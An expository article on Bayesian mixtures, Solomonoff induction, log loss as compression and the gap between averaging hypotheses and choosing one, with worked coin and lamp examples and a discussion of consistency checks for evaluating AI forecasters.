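# Bayesian mixtures and single world models in ideal predictors

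## Prediction, hypotheses and consistency checks

A Bayesian mixture predicts by taking a weighted average of the forecasts of many hypotheses. A hypothesis gains weight when it gave a high probability to what then happened, and loses weight otherwise. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, extended the idea to a mixture over every hypothesis that a computer can run, with more weight on simpler hypotheses. Theorists still use this mixture as a model of the ideal predictor.

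A world model is a single account of how things are and how they change, from which answers to many questions follow. For example, an astronomer uses a world model when working out eclipses, tides and the dates of the seasons from one theory of the solar system. A mixture instead holds many candidate accounts, each with a weight, and these may disagree with one another. The difference matters because some researchers propose to test AI systems by checking whether their answers to related questions are consistent. Such a test does not necessarily examine a single world model, since the system may be using a mixture.

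### Log loss and code length

In the basic setting, a sequence arrives one symbol at a time. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines a predictor as a rule that takes everything seen so far and returns a probability for each possible next symbol. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013, written in the 1980s) treats every problem of induction as extending a long string of symbols. For example, if the weather so far is written in some code, forecasting tomorrow's weather means predicting the next stretch of the string. A language model does the same with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

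A predictor can be scored by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit for a symbol given probability 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and ten bits for 1/1024. The loss is zero if the predictor gave the symbol probability 1, and infinite if it gave the symbol probability 0. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the total loss over a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

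The text "cab" is written in a four-letter alphabet. Predictor A assigns every letter a probability of 1/4 at each step. Predictor B has learned something about the language and assigns the three letters probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 in turn.

- A: 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64, and the loss is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 bits.
- B: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16, and the loss is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 bits.

Those totals are also the approximate sizes of compressed files. Suppose a sender and a receiver both run predictor B and use a method called arithmetic coding. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per possible first letter, each as wide as that letter's probability, and keeps the segment for "c". The sender then divides that segment in the same way for the second letter, and so on. After "cab" the remaining segment is 1/16 wide, and about four binary digits are enough to locate it. The receiver makes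 the same divisions to recover the letters. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) gives the code's length as within about one bit of the text's summed log loss, a negligible difference for long texts. So training a model to lower its log loss is the same as training it to make the compressed file smaller.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026) turned this into a benchmark in *Uncheatable Eval*. They collected 7,000 samples of newly published text and computed how far each of 80 models would compress them. Gemma-4-31B (31 billion parameters) would compress the samples to 6.00% of their original size on average, with 3.16% for C++ code and 9.17% for English fiction. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers for such a test. These percentages leave out the space needed to store the model, which a real receiver would also need.

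### Hypotheses and their weighted average

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses "hypothesis" to mean a rule that assigns a probability to every possible string of observations. "The coin is fair" gives each particular run of ten tosses a probability of 1/1024. "The cards lie in this order" gives one string probability 1 and all others 0. The definition does not require a mechanism behind the probabilities, though there often is one. A bare table of probabilities is also a hypothesis, so a hypothesis can fall well short of being a world model.

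Before any data arrive, each hypothesis h has a prior weight w(h), and the weights add up to one. The mixture's probability for a string x, usually written with the Greek letter ξ, is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x),

where h(x) is the probability that hypothesis h assigns to x and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Once x has happened, Bayes' rule gives the posterior weights:

w(h | x) = w(h) · h(x) / ξ(x).

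The mixture's probability for the next symbol is the average of the hypotheses' probabilities for it, using these new weights. Dividing the mixture's probability for the string with that symbol added by its probability for the string without it gives the same number.

For example, a predictor might assign prior weight 3/4 to the hypothesis that a coin is fair and 1/4 to the hypothesis that it is a trick coin that always lands heads. Three heads in a row have probability 1/8 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so their probability under the mixture is the weighted average, 3/4 × 1/8 + 1/4 × 1 = 11/32. After three heads, the posterior weights are 3/11 for the fair coin and 8/11 for the trick coin. The mixture's probability of a fourth head is then 3/11 × 1/2 + 8/11 × 1 = 19/22, or about 86%, which differs from the probability under either hypothesis (1/2 or 1). If the fourth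 toss lands tails instead, the trick coin's weight falls to zero and the mixture's probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2.

A Bayesian mixture keeps every hypothesis that agrees with the observations, a policy Rathmanner and Hutter trace to Epicurus. Alone, this policy is useless because it doesn't rank the hypotheses. A watch that shows one o'clock agrees with its being one o'clock, but also with its being three o'clock and the watch being two hours slow, so nobody could tell the time without ranking the two. William of Ockham's preference for simple theories supplies a ranking, and prior weights combine the two principles by keeping the slow-watch hypothesis but giving it a small share of belief. Rathmanner and Hutter also point out that a forecaster can predict well without first working out which hypothesis is true. Averaging guarantees that the mixture's total loss exceeds that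 of any one of its hypotheses by at most a fixed number of bits.

### Solomonoff's universal mixture

Bayes' rule does not specify which hypotheses to include or how to weight them initially. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed using a universal Turing machine to determine both. This is an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer given the right program. A string's prior probability then depends on the length of the input the machine needs to produce it.

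The later paper describes the procedure with a coin. Flip it over and over, feed the machine a 1 for heads and a 0 for tails, and let it treat the resulting noise as a program. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. Any particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Adding up the programs that produce x gives

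M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where each program counts once, without any idle bits at its end. A string of a million ones has a very short program and so a high probability. For a string with no pattern, the shortest program more or less has to spell the string out.

The preference for simplicity in Solomonoff induction follows from counting programs, so it doesn't have to be added by hand. If all 20-bit programs are equally likely, a program that uses only its first 10 bits is 1,024 times as likely as one that needs all 20, because its remaining 10 bits can be anything.

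Each program here prints one fixed string, whereas the hypotheses about the coin assigned probabilities, but the two approaches are nearly equivalent. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, an online exposition, connects them by splitting the random input in two. The first part describes a hypothesis, and the rest supplies the chance events that the hypothesis calls for. A hypothesis with an n-bit description then has a weight of at least 2⁻ⁿ, and more if other descriptions also lead to it. The more usual version counts only the shortest description, and Rathmanner and Hutter report that the resulting mixture agrees with M up to a constant factor.

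Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of "x followed by 0" and "x followed by 1" can add up to less than the probability of x. Solomonoff's prediction formula corrects for this by dividing M(x1) by M(x0) + M(x1), so that the probabilities for the next symbol add up to one.

No computer can calculate M exactly. Solomonoff's informal explanation is that a short program for x amounts to a regularity in x, and however long people search, they can never be sure they have found the last one. Sterkenburg gives a short proof of a more general fact, that no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable pattern. The proof goes back to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a symbol to which it gave a probability of one half or less. A program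 can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is a computable pattern. But the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit on every symbol, so it never learns the pattern.

M(x) can be approximated from below by running more programs for longer, though we can never tell how much of the sum is still missing. Solomonoff held in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that the incomputability does not prevent practical use. Sterkenburg is more critical of the idea that the construction gives machine learning a theoretical ideal. This dispute has little bearing on the mixture structure, since any workable approximation that keeps several programs and weights them by their track record is also a mixture.

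### Checking answers that nobody can grade

Log loss can score a prediction only after the outcome is known. A forecast about 2035 can't be scored until then, and for some questions humans may never be able to determine the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) addresses this problem for AI systems that surpass human experts. It proposes checking whether a model's answers to several questions are consistent with each other, rather than whether each answer is correct. If the questions are logically related in a known way, the correct answers must satisfy a corresponding relation, and a person can check whether the model's answers satisfy it without knowing the correct ones.

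Negation is the simplest check. The probability that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the probability that they won't must add up to one. The paraphrase check requires two wordings of the same question to get the same probability. Monotonicity applies to quantities that can move in only one direction. For example, the men's 100-metre world record time forecast for a later year must not be higher than the one forecast for an earlier year.

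Consistency checks are appealing because they let people find errors in a model that has more expertise than they do. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human, but Fluri and colleagues found positions in which rotating or mirroring the board, which changes nothing in the game, shifted its estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but then granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse, which someone with no legal training can see is wrong.

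An inconsistency shows that at least one of the clashing answers is wrong, but not which one. A clean result proves even less. Imel and Qi (2026) note in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* that a system which answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question passes the negation check perfectly but provides no information.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extends the list to ten checks and measures failures in money. In its example, a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. Someone who bets at those odds will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the Democrats win and another 60 cents for the matching Republican ticket, spending $1.20 to get back at most one dollar. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book. A forecaster can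 avoid one by being probabilistically coherent, which means that all its stated probabilities fit a single probability distribution.

A mixture meets that standard. After three heads, the mixture in the coin example gives heads a probability of 19/22 and tails 3/22, which add up to one, and no set of bets at its odds can guarantee it a loss. But it is less clear what the check tests in a mixture. Fluri and colleagues write that an AI trusted with forecasts should have a logically consistent world model. Paleka and colleagues use two yardsticks, one of which is an imaginary forecaster that runs a world model many times and counts how often the event occurs. The coin mixture passes the negation check even though its two hypotheses contradict each other about what kind of coin it is, and neither hypothesis alone gives the probabilities that passed.

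Imel and Qi asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for the probability of a claim and, in another call, for the probability of its opposite. Over 2,304 cases, the two probabilities added up to 1.18 on average. Imel and Qi point out that each call is a separate context, and that the axioms of probability alone do not require answers from different contexts to agree. For a mixture, the wording of a question is also data, and it can shift weight from one hypothesis to another before the answer comes. When the data are human writing, some of those hypotheses are about the facts and others are about who is speaking, what they know and what they want. If the best predictor is a mixture, it is therefore unclear whose beliefs a consistency check examines.

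## Averaging over hypotheses compared with choosing the best one

A forecaster with several hypotheses can average their predictions, or pick one and use only that. Picking one takes less work because the forecaster can drop the others, and it resembles what scientists do when they settle on a theory. Averaging has a much stronger guarantee, which takes only a few lines to prove.

### How much a mixture can lose

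The mixture's probability for a string x is a sum of terms of the form w(h) · h(x). None of these terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x), for every hypothesis h in the mixture.

Mathematicians call this property dominance. Suppose h has a ten-bit description and a prior weight of 1/1024. Whatever string turns up, the mixture gives it at least 1/1024 of the probability that h gives it. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns this into a statement about log loss:

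loss of the mixture ≤ loss of h + log(1/w(h)).

With base-2 logarithms, the extra term is ten bits in this case. The literature mostly uses natural logarithms, which give ln(1/w(h)), or 6.9 nats for the same hypothesis (one nat is 1.44 bits). The ten bits are a total for the whole sequence, so over a million symbols the mixture loses on average at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per symbol more than h does.

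The derivation doesn't assume that h is true, or even that the data are random, so Sterkenburg treats the result as a comparison between predictors that holds on any sequence.

If h is true, meaning that the data come from the probabilities h assigns, the mixture's probabilities approach the true ones. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves this for any finite alphabet. At each step, the average extra log loss from predicting with the mixture instead of the true probabilities is at least the sum, over the possible symbols, of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. Since the extra losses total at most ln(1/w(h)) on average over the whole infinite sequence, so do the squared differences. For the ten-bit hypothesis, the mixture's probability for a given symbol will therefore be off by more than 0.1 at most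 693 times on average, however long the sequence runs.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a simpler, two-line argument for the case where the true hypothesis allows only one sequence. The mixture's probability for the true sequence cannot rise as the sequence gets longer, and by dominance it cannot fall below w(h), so it must level off above zero. Because this probability is the product of all the next-symbol probabilities so far, those probabilities must approach one.

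The true distribution may also be missing from the list. If the list contains a hypothesis whose total expected log loss exceeds the true distribution's by at most c, the bound becomes ln(1/w) + c, where w is that hypothesis's weight. If this excess keeps growing with every symbol even for the closest hypothesis, the mixture's total log loss still exceeds that hypothesis's by at most ln(1/w), but the mixture's probabilities need not approach the true ones.

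### Two codes for ten coin tosses

The best single hypothesis for a string x is the one with the largest product w(h) · h(x). Statisticians call it the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, choice. The same choice minimises a code length,

−log₂ w(h) − log₂ h(x),

where the first part is the number of bits needed to name the hypothesis and the second is the number needed to record the data with its help. For this reason the rule also goes by the name of two-part minimum description length (MDL), although some statisticians reserve that term for more refined codes.

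The two-part code is always at least as long as the mixture's code, which has length −log₂ ξ(x). Subtracting one from the other gives the exact difference:

−log₂ [w(h) · h(x)] + log₂ ξ(x) = −log₂ [w(h) · h(x) / ξ(x)] = −log₂ w(h | x).

By Bayes' rule, the fraction in the middle is the posterior weight of h. So averaging saves one bit if the best hypothesis has a posterior weight of 1/2, and ten bits if it has 1/1024. It saves nothing only if the best hypothesis has all the weight.

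For example, a coin may be fair (prior weight 1/2), land heads with probability 0.8 (prior weight 1/4), or land heads with probability 0.2 (prior weight 1/4). Someone tosses it ten times and gets a particular sequence with eight heads.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of the sequence | Two-part code | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/2 | 0.000977 | 11.00 bits | 0.225 |
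| 0.8 heads | 1/4 | 0.00671 | 9.22 bits | 0.774 |
| 0.2 heads | 1/4 | 0.0000016 | 21.22 bits | 0.0002 |

The mixture gives the sequence a probability of 0.00217, which corresponds to a code of 8.85 bits. The best single hypothesis is 0.8 heads, with a two-part code of 9.22 bits. The mixture's code is 0.37 bits shorter, which matches the formula's value of −log₂ 0.774. For the next toss, the best hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.8. The mixture gives 0.225 × 0.5 + 0.774 × 0.8 + 0.0002 × 0.2, or about 0.732. This is lower mainly because the mixture includes the remaining 0.225 probability that the coin is fair.

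The table also illustrates the earlier bound. Someone who knew from the start that the coin was the 0.8 one would need only 7.22 bits to record the tosses. The mixture needs 1.63 bits more, which is within the two-bit bound. In general, the mixture's excess over a hypothesis is the logarithm of the ratio of that hypothesis's posterior weight to its prior weight, here log₂(0.774/0.25). The excess reaches two bits only if the hypothesis ends up with all the weight.

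### Three ways to predict with a chosen hypothesis

The next symbol may change which hypothesis is best, so there is more than one way to predict with the best hypothesis. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, by Poland and Hutter, distinguishes three methods, which give different results for the same coin after a single toss that lands heads. The products w(h) · h(x) are then 0.25 for the fair coin, 0.20 for the 0.8 coin and 0.05 for the 0.2 coin, so the fair coin is still the best choice.

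- The static method picks the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses its prediction. It gives heads a probability of 0.5.
- The dynamic method finds the best hypothesis separately for each possible continuation. For two heads this is the 0.8 coin, with a product of 0.16. For heads then tails it is the fair coin, with 0.125. Dividing both by the current best product, 0.25, gives 0.64 and 0.5. These add up to more than one, and rescaling them gives heads a probability of 0.56.
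- The hybrid method makes the same choices as the dynamic one but leaves the prior weights out of the division. For heads it gives 0.64/0.5 = 1.28, which isn't a probability at all until someone rescales it.

The mixture gives 0.59. Poland and Hutter say the static method is used everywhere in machine learning. An engineer roughly follows it when they train a neural network with a penalty on complexity and then predict with that one network.

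If the true hypothesis is on the list, both the static and the dynamic predictions converge to the true probabilities, but with a far weaker guarantee than the mixture's. The mixture's expected squared errors total at most ln(1/w). Poland and Hutter's bound is 1/w + ln(1/w) for the rescaled dynamic method and of the order of 1/w for the static method. For a ten-bit hypothesis, the bound is about 1,031 for the dynamic method and 6.9 for the mixture; for a 20-bit hypothesis, it is about a million and 14, respectively. The mixture's bound grows in proportion to the true hypothesis's description length, while the bound for a single choice roughly doubles with every extra bit. The hybrid method has no such bound, and its predictions converge only if the choice of best hypothesis eventually settles.

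A large upper bound doesn't prove that the errors are large, so Poland and Hutter construct a case where they are. Their example uses strings of ones and zeros, but a lamp can illustrate it. There are 1,024 hypotheses, all with equal weight. Under one of them, the lamp lights every day forever. Under each of the others, it fails for good on a different day, from day 1 to day 1,023. In fact the lamp never fails.

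On each day through day 1,023, the best hypothesis that implies the lamp will light that day has a product of 1/1024, and so does the best one that implies it will fail. The dynamic method therefore gives each outcome a probability of one half every day and loses 1,023 bits in total. The mixture adds up all the hypotheses that imply each outcome. On the first day, 1,023 hypotheses imply that the lamp will light and one implies that it will fail, so the mixture gives failure a probability of 1/1024. That probability reaches one half only on day 1,023, when two hypotheses are left. The mixture loses ten bits in total, exactly the maximum that dominance allows. The squared errors add up to about 511 for the dynamic method and 1.3 for the mixture.

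Here the static method's accuracy depends on how the forecaster breaks ties. A forecaster who favours the hypothesis that the lamp lasts forever predicts perfectly, while one who picks "it fails today" every morning is wrong 1,023 times in a row.

The lamp hypotheses are unusual because each makes a fixed prediction about a particular date. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, asked whether the gap disappears for ordinary coins, where each hypothesis is a fixed probability of heads, and found that it doesn't always. In their hard case the coin is fair, and the rival hypotheses have probabilities of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2, each with the same weight as the true hypothesis. If that weight corresponds to 20 bits, the static method's squared errors total at least about 12,000, while the mixture's total stays below 14.

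But these errors do less harm than their total suggests. The expected error on any one toss stays small and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of tosses, and most of the total builds up very late, in tiny amounts. The gap also closes when hypotheses of similar weight are not too crowded around the true value, because the total error from choosing one hypothesis is then again proportional to the length of the true hypothesis's description. In simulations with simple binary fractions as the candidate probabilities, that total was at most half the description length. Choosing one hypothesis therefore often predicts almost as well as averaging, though in the worst case its total error is exponentially larger.

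### When the weight gathers on one hypothesis

The posterior weights of two hypotheses g and h have the ratio

w(g | x) / w(h | x) = [w(g) / w(h)] × [g(x) / h(x)].

The mixture's probability cancels out when two hypotheses are compared, so their odds change only according to how well each predicted the data relative to the other. For the three-way coin, every head multiplies the odds of the 0.8 coin against the fair coin by 1.6, and every tail multiplies them by 0.4. The odds start at 1 to 2 and reach about 3.4 to 1 after eight heads and two tails. If heads keep coming up 80% of the time, the odds pass a hundred million to one by the hundredth toss. By then the advantage of averaging is negligible, and the mixture's prediction is practically the same as the best hypothesis's.

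The weight concentrates on one hypothesis when that hypothesis keeps assigning higher probabilities to what happens than its rivals do. It may not concentrate if the true hypothesis is not in the mixture. Suppose the mixture contains a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, but the actual coin lands heads about 66% of the time. Neither hypothesis gains on the other on average, so the odds between them keep fluctuating for as long as the coin is tossed.

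Even when the true hypothesis is among the candidates, the best hypothesis can keep changing. In an example from Poland and Hutter, one hypothesis gives heads the probabilities 3/4, 3/4, 15/16, 15/16 and so on, and the other gives 1/2, 7/8, 7/8, 31/32, 31/32 and so on. If every toss lands heads and the prior weights are suitable, the best hypothesis changes at every toss, forever, by a shrinking margin, and the posterior stays close to an even split. Meanwhile both hypotheses, and therefore the mixture, give heads a probability that approaches one. Poland and Hutter also state that the best hypothesis eventually stops changing, with probability one, if every hypothesis treats the symbols as independent of each other and the true one keeps the probability of each possible symbol above some fixed minimum.

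The difference between a mixture and a single world model matters most when hypotheses agree on everything observed so far. Then g(x)/h(x) equals one, and the hypotheses' relative weights stay the same as in the prior. After 500 days of light, 524 lamp hypotheses survive, each with a posterior weight of 1/524, or about 0.2%. Although no single hypothesis has much weight, the mixture gives the lamp a 99.8% chance of lighting the next day. At this point the two-part code for the data takes ten bits, and the mixture's code takes about one.

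Waiting would separate the hypotheses in the lamp's case, but it doesn't always help. Another of Poland and Hutter's examples has two hypotheses about a coin. Under the first, with prior weight 2/3, every toss is fair. Under the second, with weight 1/3, the first toss is certain to land heads and all later tosses are fair. If the first toss lands heads, both hypotheses have a posterior weight of 1/2 from then on. The mixture's probability of heads is then 1/2 for every later toss, which is correct under either hypothesis. The predictions have converged completely, but no later toss can help determine whether the first could have landed tails.

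This is compatible with the convergence theorem, which concerns only the mixture's predictions. As data come in, the weight is expected to gather on the hypotheses that predict like the true one, and it can stay divided among them. Rathmanner and Hutter are untroubled by this, since scientists often revise or overturn their models, and for practical decisions only the predictions matter. That holds for decisions that depend on the next observation. It is less comforting for someone who wants to know what the predictor implies about a matter the data never settle, because there the surviving hypotheses can disagree completely and the mixture simply reports a compromise set by their prior weights. (The list of hypotheses is itself not unique, since different lists can average to the same mixture.)

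### Doubts about the universal mixture

Dominance holds whether the list of hypotheses contains three coins or every program. The claim that Solomonoff's mixture is an ideal for all prediction depends on including every program. Sterkenburg accepts the theorems but disputes this claim.

One objection is that the universal mixture may not count as a prediction method at all. A mixture of all computable predictors does about as well as each of them, but by Putnam's argument it can't be computable itself. Leonid Levin widened the list to include hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and this wider list does contain its own mixture. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities. While both are still rising, the ratio can move either way, so a program can converge on the prediction without any way to tell whether its latest revision was an improvement. To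 use the prediction, someone has to stop revising it at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which will fail on some computable pattern.

Another doubt concerns the choice of universal machine, which determines which hypotheses count as simple. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that on some machines the program for "ten zeros, then ones forever" is shorter than the one for "zeros forever". After ten zeros, a predictor based on such a machine can predict a one, although most people would expect another zero.

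Defenders usually answer that predictors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. When critics object that none of these predictors is computable, defenders answer that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that the two answers don't work together. Every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may do so for different sequences. They are then not guaranteed to converge, and the same evidence may even drive them towards complete disagreement. This argument is damaging to anyone who needs both answers, such as someone who wants to build something on Solomonoff's model.

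A smaller difficulty is that the predictor, even in its uncomputable version, fails to converge on certain individual random sequences. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends earlier proofs of this. The convergence theorem allows these exceptions because such sequences have probability zero under the true hypothesis.

Sterkenburg's best-known criticism concerns Occam's razor. In the slides for a talk, *Occam's data-compressor*, Sterkenburg sets out the argument meant to justify the razor: predictors of a certain type prefer simplicity, and predictors of that type are reliable in essentially every case, so predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable. But the reliability comes from dominance, and the proof of dominance doesn't depend on simplicity. It works for any weights, as long as every hypothesis gets a positive one. Sterkenburg also shows that the universal priors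 don't have to come from feeding fair coin tosses to a machine. Many other random sources yield the same family of priors, and with those sources short programs need not be the most probable. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, concludes that the real assumption behind the method is effectiveness, which means roughly that the data have some pattern a computer could capture.

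Hutter gives the best answer to the question of which weights to choose when any positive ones will do. The bound is ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis, so a forecaster would like every hypothesis to have a large weight, but the weights can't add up to more than one. Suppose a program of k bits computes some set of weights. Any hypothesis with a large weight in that set also has a short description, which consists of the program followed by a short code that picks out the hypothesis. Weights based on the shortest description therefore give a bound at most about k bits worse than the program's weights do, whichever hypothesis is true, but there is no such guarantee in the other direction.

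This gives simplicity a role that dominance alone does not, and it seems a good reason to use such weights when nothing else is known. But it falls short of what defenders of Occam's razor wanted, because it doesn't show that the world is simple, and the fixed number of bits depends on the machine and could be enormous. Hutter expects the number to be modest for "natural" machines, but choosing a natural machine already requires judging what counts as simple. Sterkenburg makes the related point that every predictor someone could actually run favours strings that are short in some code, so the advice to prefer simplicity is empty until someone specifies the code.

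The dispute also arises in machine learning. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) links the success of neural networks to Solomonoff induction. As Sterkenburg recounts, the paper reports that a network with random parameters mostly computed simple functions, as measured by a standard compression algorithm, and notes a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but the comparison nearly meaningless, because any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor under a suitable choice of universal machine. On this view, it is more useful to ask what particular bias a network has and what kind of data that bias suits.

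Sterkenburg makes the stronger argument on the question of an ideal for machine learning. There are infinitely many universal mixtures, none can run on a computer, and calling a real system an approximation to one of them explains little about it. But the case for averaging doesn't depend on having an ideal, because the guarantee of ln(1/w) and the saving of −log₂ of the posterior weight hold for any list of hypotheses with any positive weights, including lists short enough to compute with.

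## In what sense a mixture is itself a single model

A weighted average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. The mixture ξ assigns a probability to every string, and the definition of a hypothesis asks for nothing more, so a mixture of many hypotheses is also one hypothesis. Take the fair coin and the trick coin with prior weights 3/4 and 1/4. If the first n tosses have all landed heads, the mixture's probability of another head is

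(2ⁿ⁺¹ + 3) / (2ⁿ⁺¹ + 6),

which gives 19/22 for n = 3, as before. Once a tail has come up, the probability is 1/2 forever. The formula doesn't mention two coins, yet a program that computes it makes the same predictions as the mixture on every sequence. The contrast between a mixture and a single model therefore can't be a contrast between many distributions and one.

### Solomonoff's programs and Levin's mixture

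Solomonoff's random-program prior and Levin's universal mixture, which averages over the wider list of hypotheses, agree up to a constant factor, so textbooks had long treated them as interchangeable. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the two constructions define exactly the same set of priors.

Splitting the random input in two, as before, turns programs into a mixture. The first bits name a machine, and a five-bit name gives that machine a weight of 1/32. Conversely, a universal machine can be built from a mixture's weights. A weight of 3/8 is 1/4 + 1/8, so its machine gets both a two-bit name and a three-bit name. An existing theorem guarantees enough names for every machine if the weights total at most one. A universal machine with these names reproduces the mixture when fed random bits.

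Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal predictors in this set, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Wood and Hutter's paper also distinguishes dominance from being a mixture. Every Solomonoff prior assigns some probability to the string stopping at any given length, because some program prints exactly that many symbols. A prior that rules out stopping before the first symbol can still dominate every hypothesis on Levin's list, but it is not a universal mixture.

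Levin's list includes the mixture itself. Substituting ξ for h in Bayes' rule gives a posterior weight of w(ξ) · ξ(x) / ξ(x) = w(ξ), so the mixture's weight within itself stays the same whatever the data.

How much a forecaster loses by picking one hypothesis instead of averaging also depends on whether an average is among the candidates. Suppose the forecaster adds the average of the 1,024 lamp hypotheses to the list as one more hypothesis, gives it prior weight 1/2, and halves the other weights to 1/2048. The mixture's predictions stay the same, but the added hypothesis is the best single choice, or tied for best, on all 1,023 days. The dynamic method's loss falls from 1,023 bits to ten, and the two-part code for 500 days of light shrinks from ten bits to about two.

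### One mixture, several lists of hypotheses

Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and a forecaster gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. A second forecaster adds the 50/50 mixture of these two hypotheses as a third hypothesis and gives all three a weight of 1/3. The mixture contributes 1/6 to each of the original two, bringing their total weights to 1/2 each, so the two forecasters make identical predictions.

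| | Two hypotheses | Three hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 80% coin after one head | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Weight of 20% coin after one head | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Weight of the average after one head | not listed | 0.33 |
| Probability of a second head | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Readers of *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* disagreed about whether two priors that give the same mixture differ in any meaningful way. Leon Lang, who wrote it, held that they do. On one reading, the world selects one of two machines at random and then runs it. On the other, one machine has been running all along and the forecaster doesn't know which. A commenter replied that the difference is only notation, because any bad predictions would be due to the mixture and not to how it was written down.

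A forecaster with all the weight on the average changes its predictions with the data in the same way as one with the weight split in two. Lang also argued that only the second can update, but withdrew the claim that this makes a practical difference. A difference remains in what one can prove, because the dominance bound on the extra loss relative to the 80% coin is one bit with two hypotheses and 1.58 bits with three, although the actual loss is the same.

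The commenter is right about prediction. The split matters only to someone who uses the weights for something else. One participant mentioned theoretical designs for AI agents that do so, but suggested that this is a defect of those designs. Reading beliefs off posterior weights requires knowing how the hypotheses overlap. In the table, the second forecaster gives the 80% coin a weight of only 0.53 after one head. The average also contains that coin, now with an internal weight of 0.8, so the forecaster's total confidence in it is 0.53 + 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.8.

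A distribution alone does not determine whether it is a mixture or a single hypothesis. Even a fair coin's distribution over ten tosses is the equal-weight average of 1,024 hypotheses that each predict one fixed sequence with certainty.

### De Finetti's representation theorem

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that some predictors behave like mixtures even if nobody built them that way. Suppose a predictor is indifferent to order, so that every rearrangement of a string has the same probability, and suppose this holds for strings of every length. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. For heads and tails, de Finetti's theorem states that there is then a distribution Π over a hidden parameter θ, the probability of heads, such that a string x with k heads in n tosses has probability

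P(x) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dΠ(θ).

The integral is a weighted average over coins with every possible bias. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) also states the theorem for larger alphabets. The probability of the next symbol is the average of its probabilities under each value of the hidden parameter, weighted by the posterior.

For example, an urn starts with one red ball and one white ball, and after each draw someone returns the ball along with another of the same colour. After k reds in n draws, the probability that the next ball is red is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The order of the colours doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. Red, red, white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and white, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The rule only counts balls and involves no hidden coin, but it gives the same predictions as a mixture over coins whose bias θ is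 spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The sequence must be extendable without limit. If two cards are drawn without replacement from a pack of one red and one black card, both orders are equally likely, but no mixture of coins reproduces these probabilities. Any such mixture gives some probability to two reds or two blacks, and here both are impossible.

For a given predictor, Π is unique because de Finetti's theorem only allows components that treat the tosses as independent. This is consistent with the two lists above. The average of the 80% and 20% coins doesn't qualify as a component, since one head raises its probability of another.

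Short sequences may not reveal a mixture's components. If someone sees a single toss from each of many coins, an even split of coins with 80% and 20% chances of heads looks just like a supply of fair ones. *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models* (2020) cites a proof that 2k − 1 draws per sequence are enough to identify k components, so three tosses per coin are enough for two kinds of coin. Two tosses are not enough, because a supply in which 36% of coins have a 90% chance of heads and 64% have a 27.5% chance produces the same pairs as the even split. The two supplies differ at three tosses, where the probability of three heads is 0.276 for the uneven supply and 0.26 for the even split.

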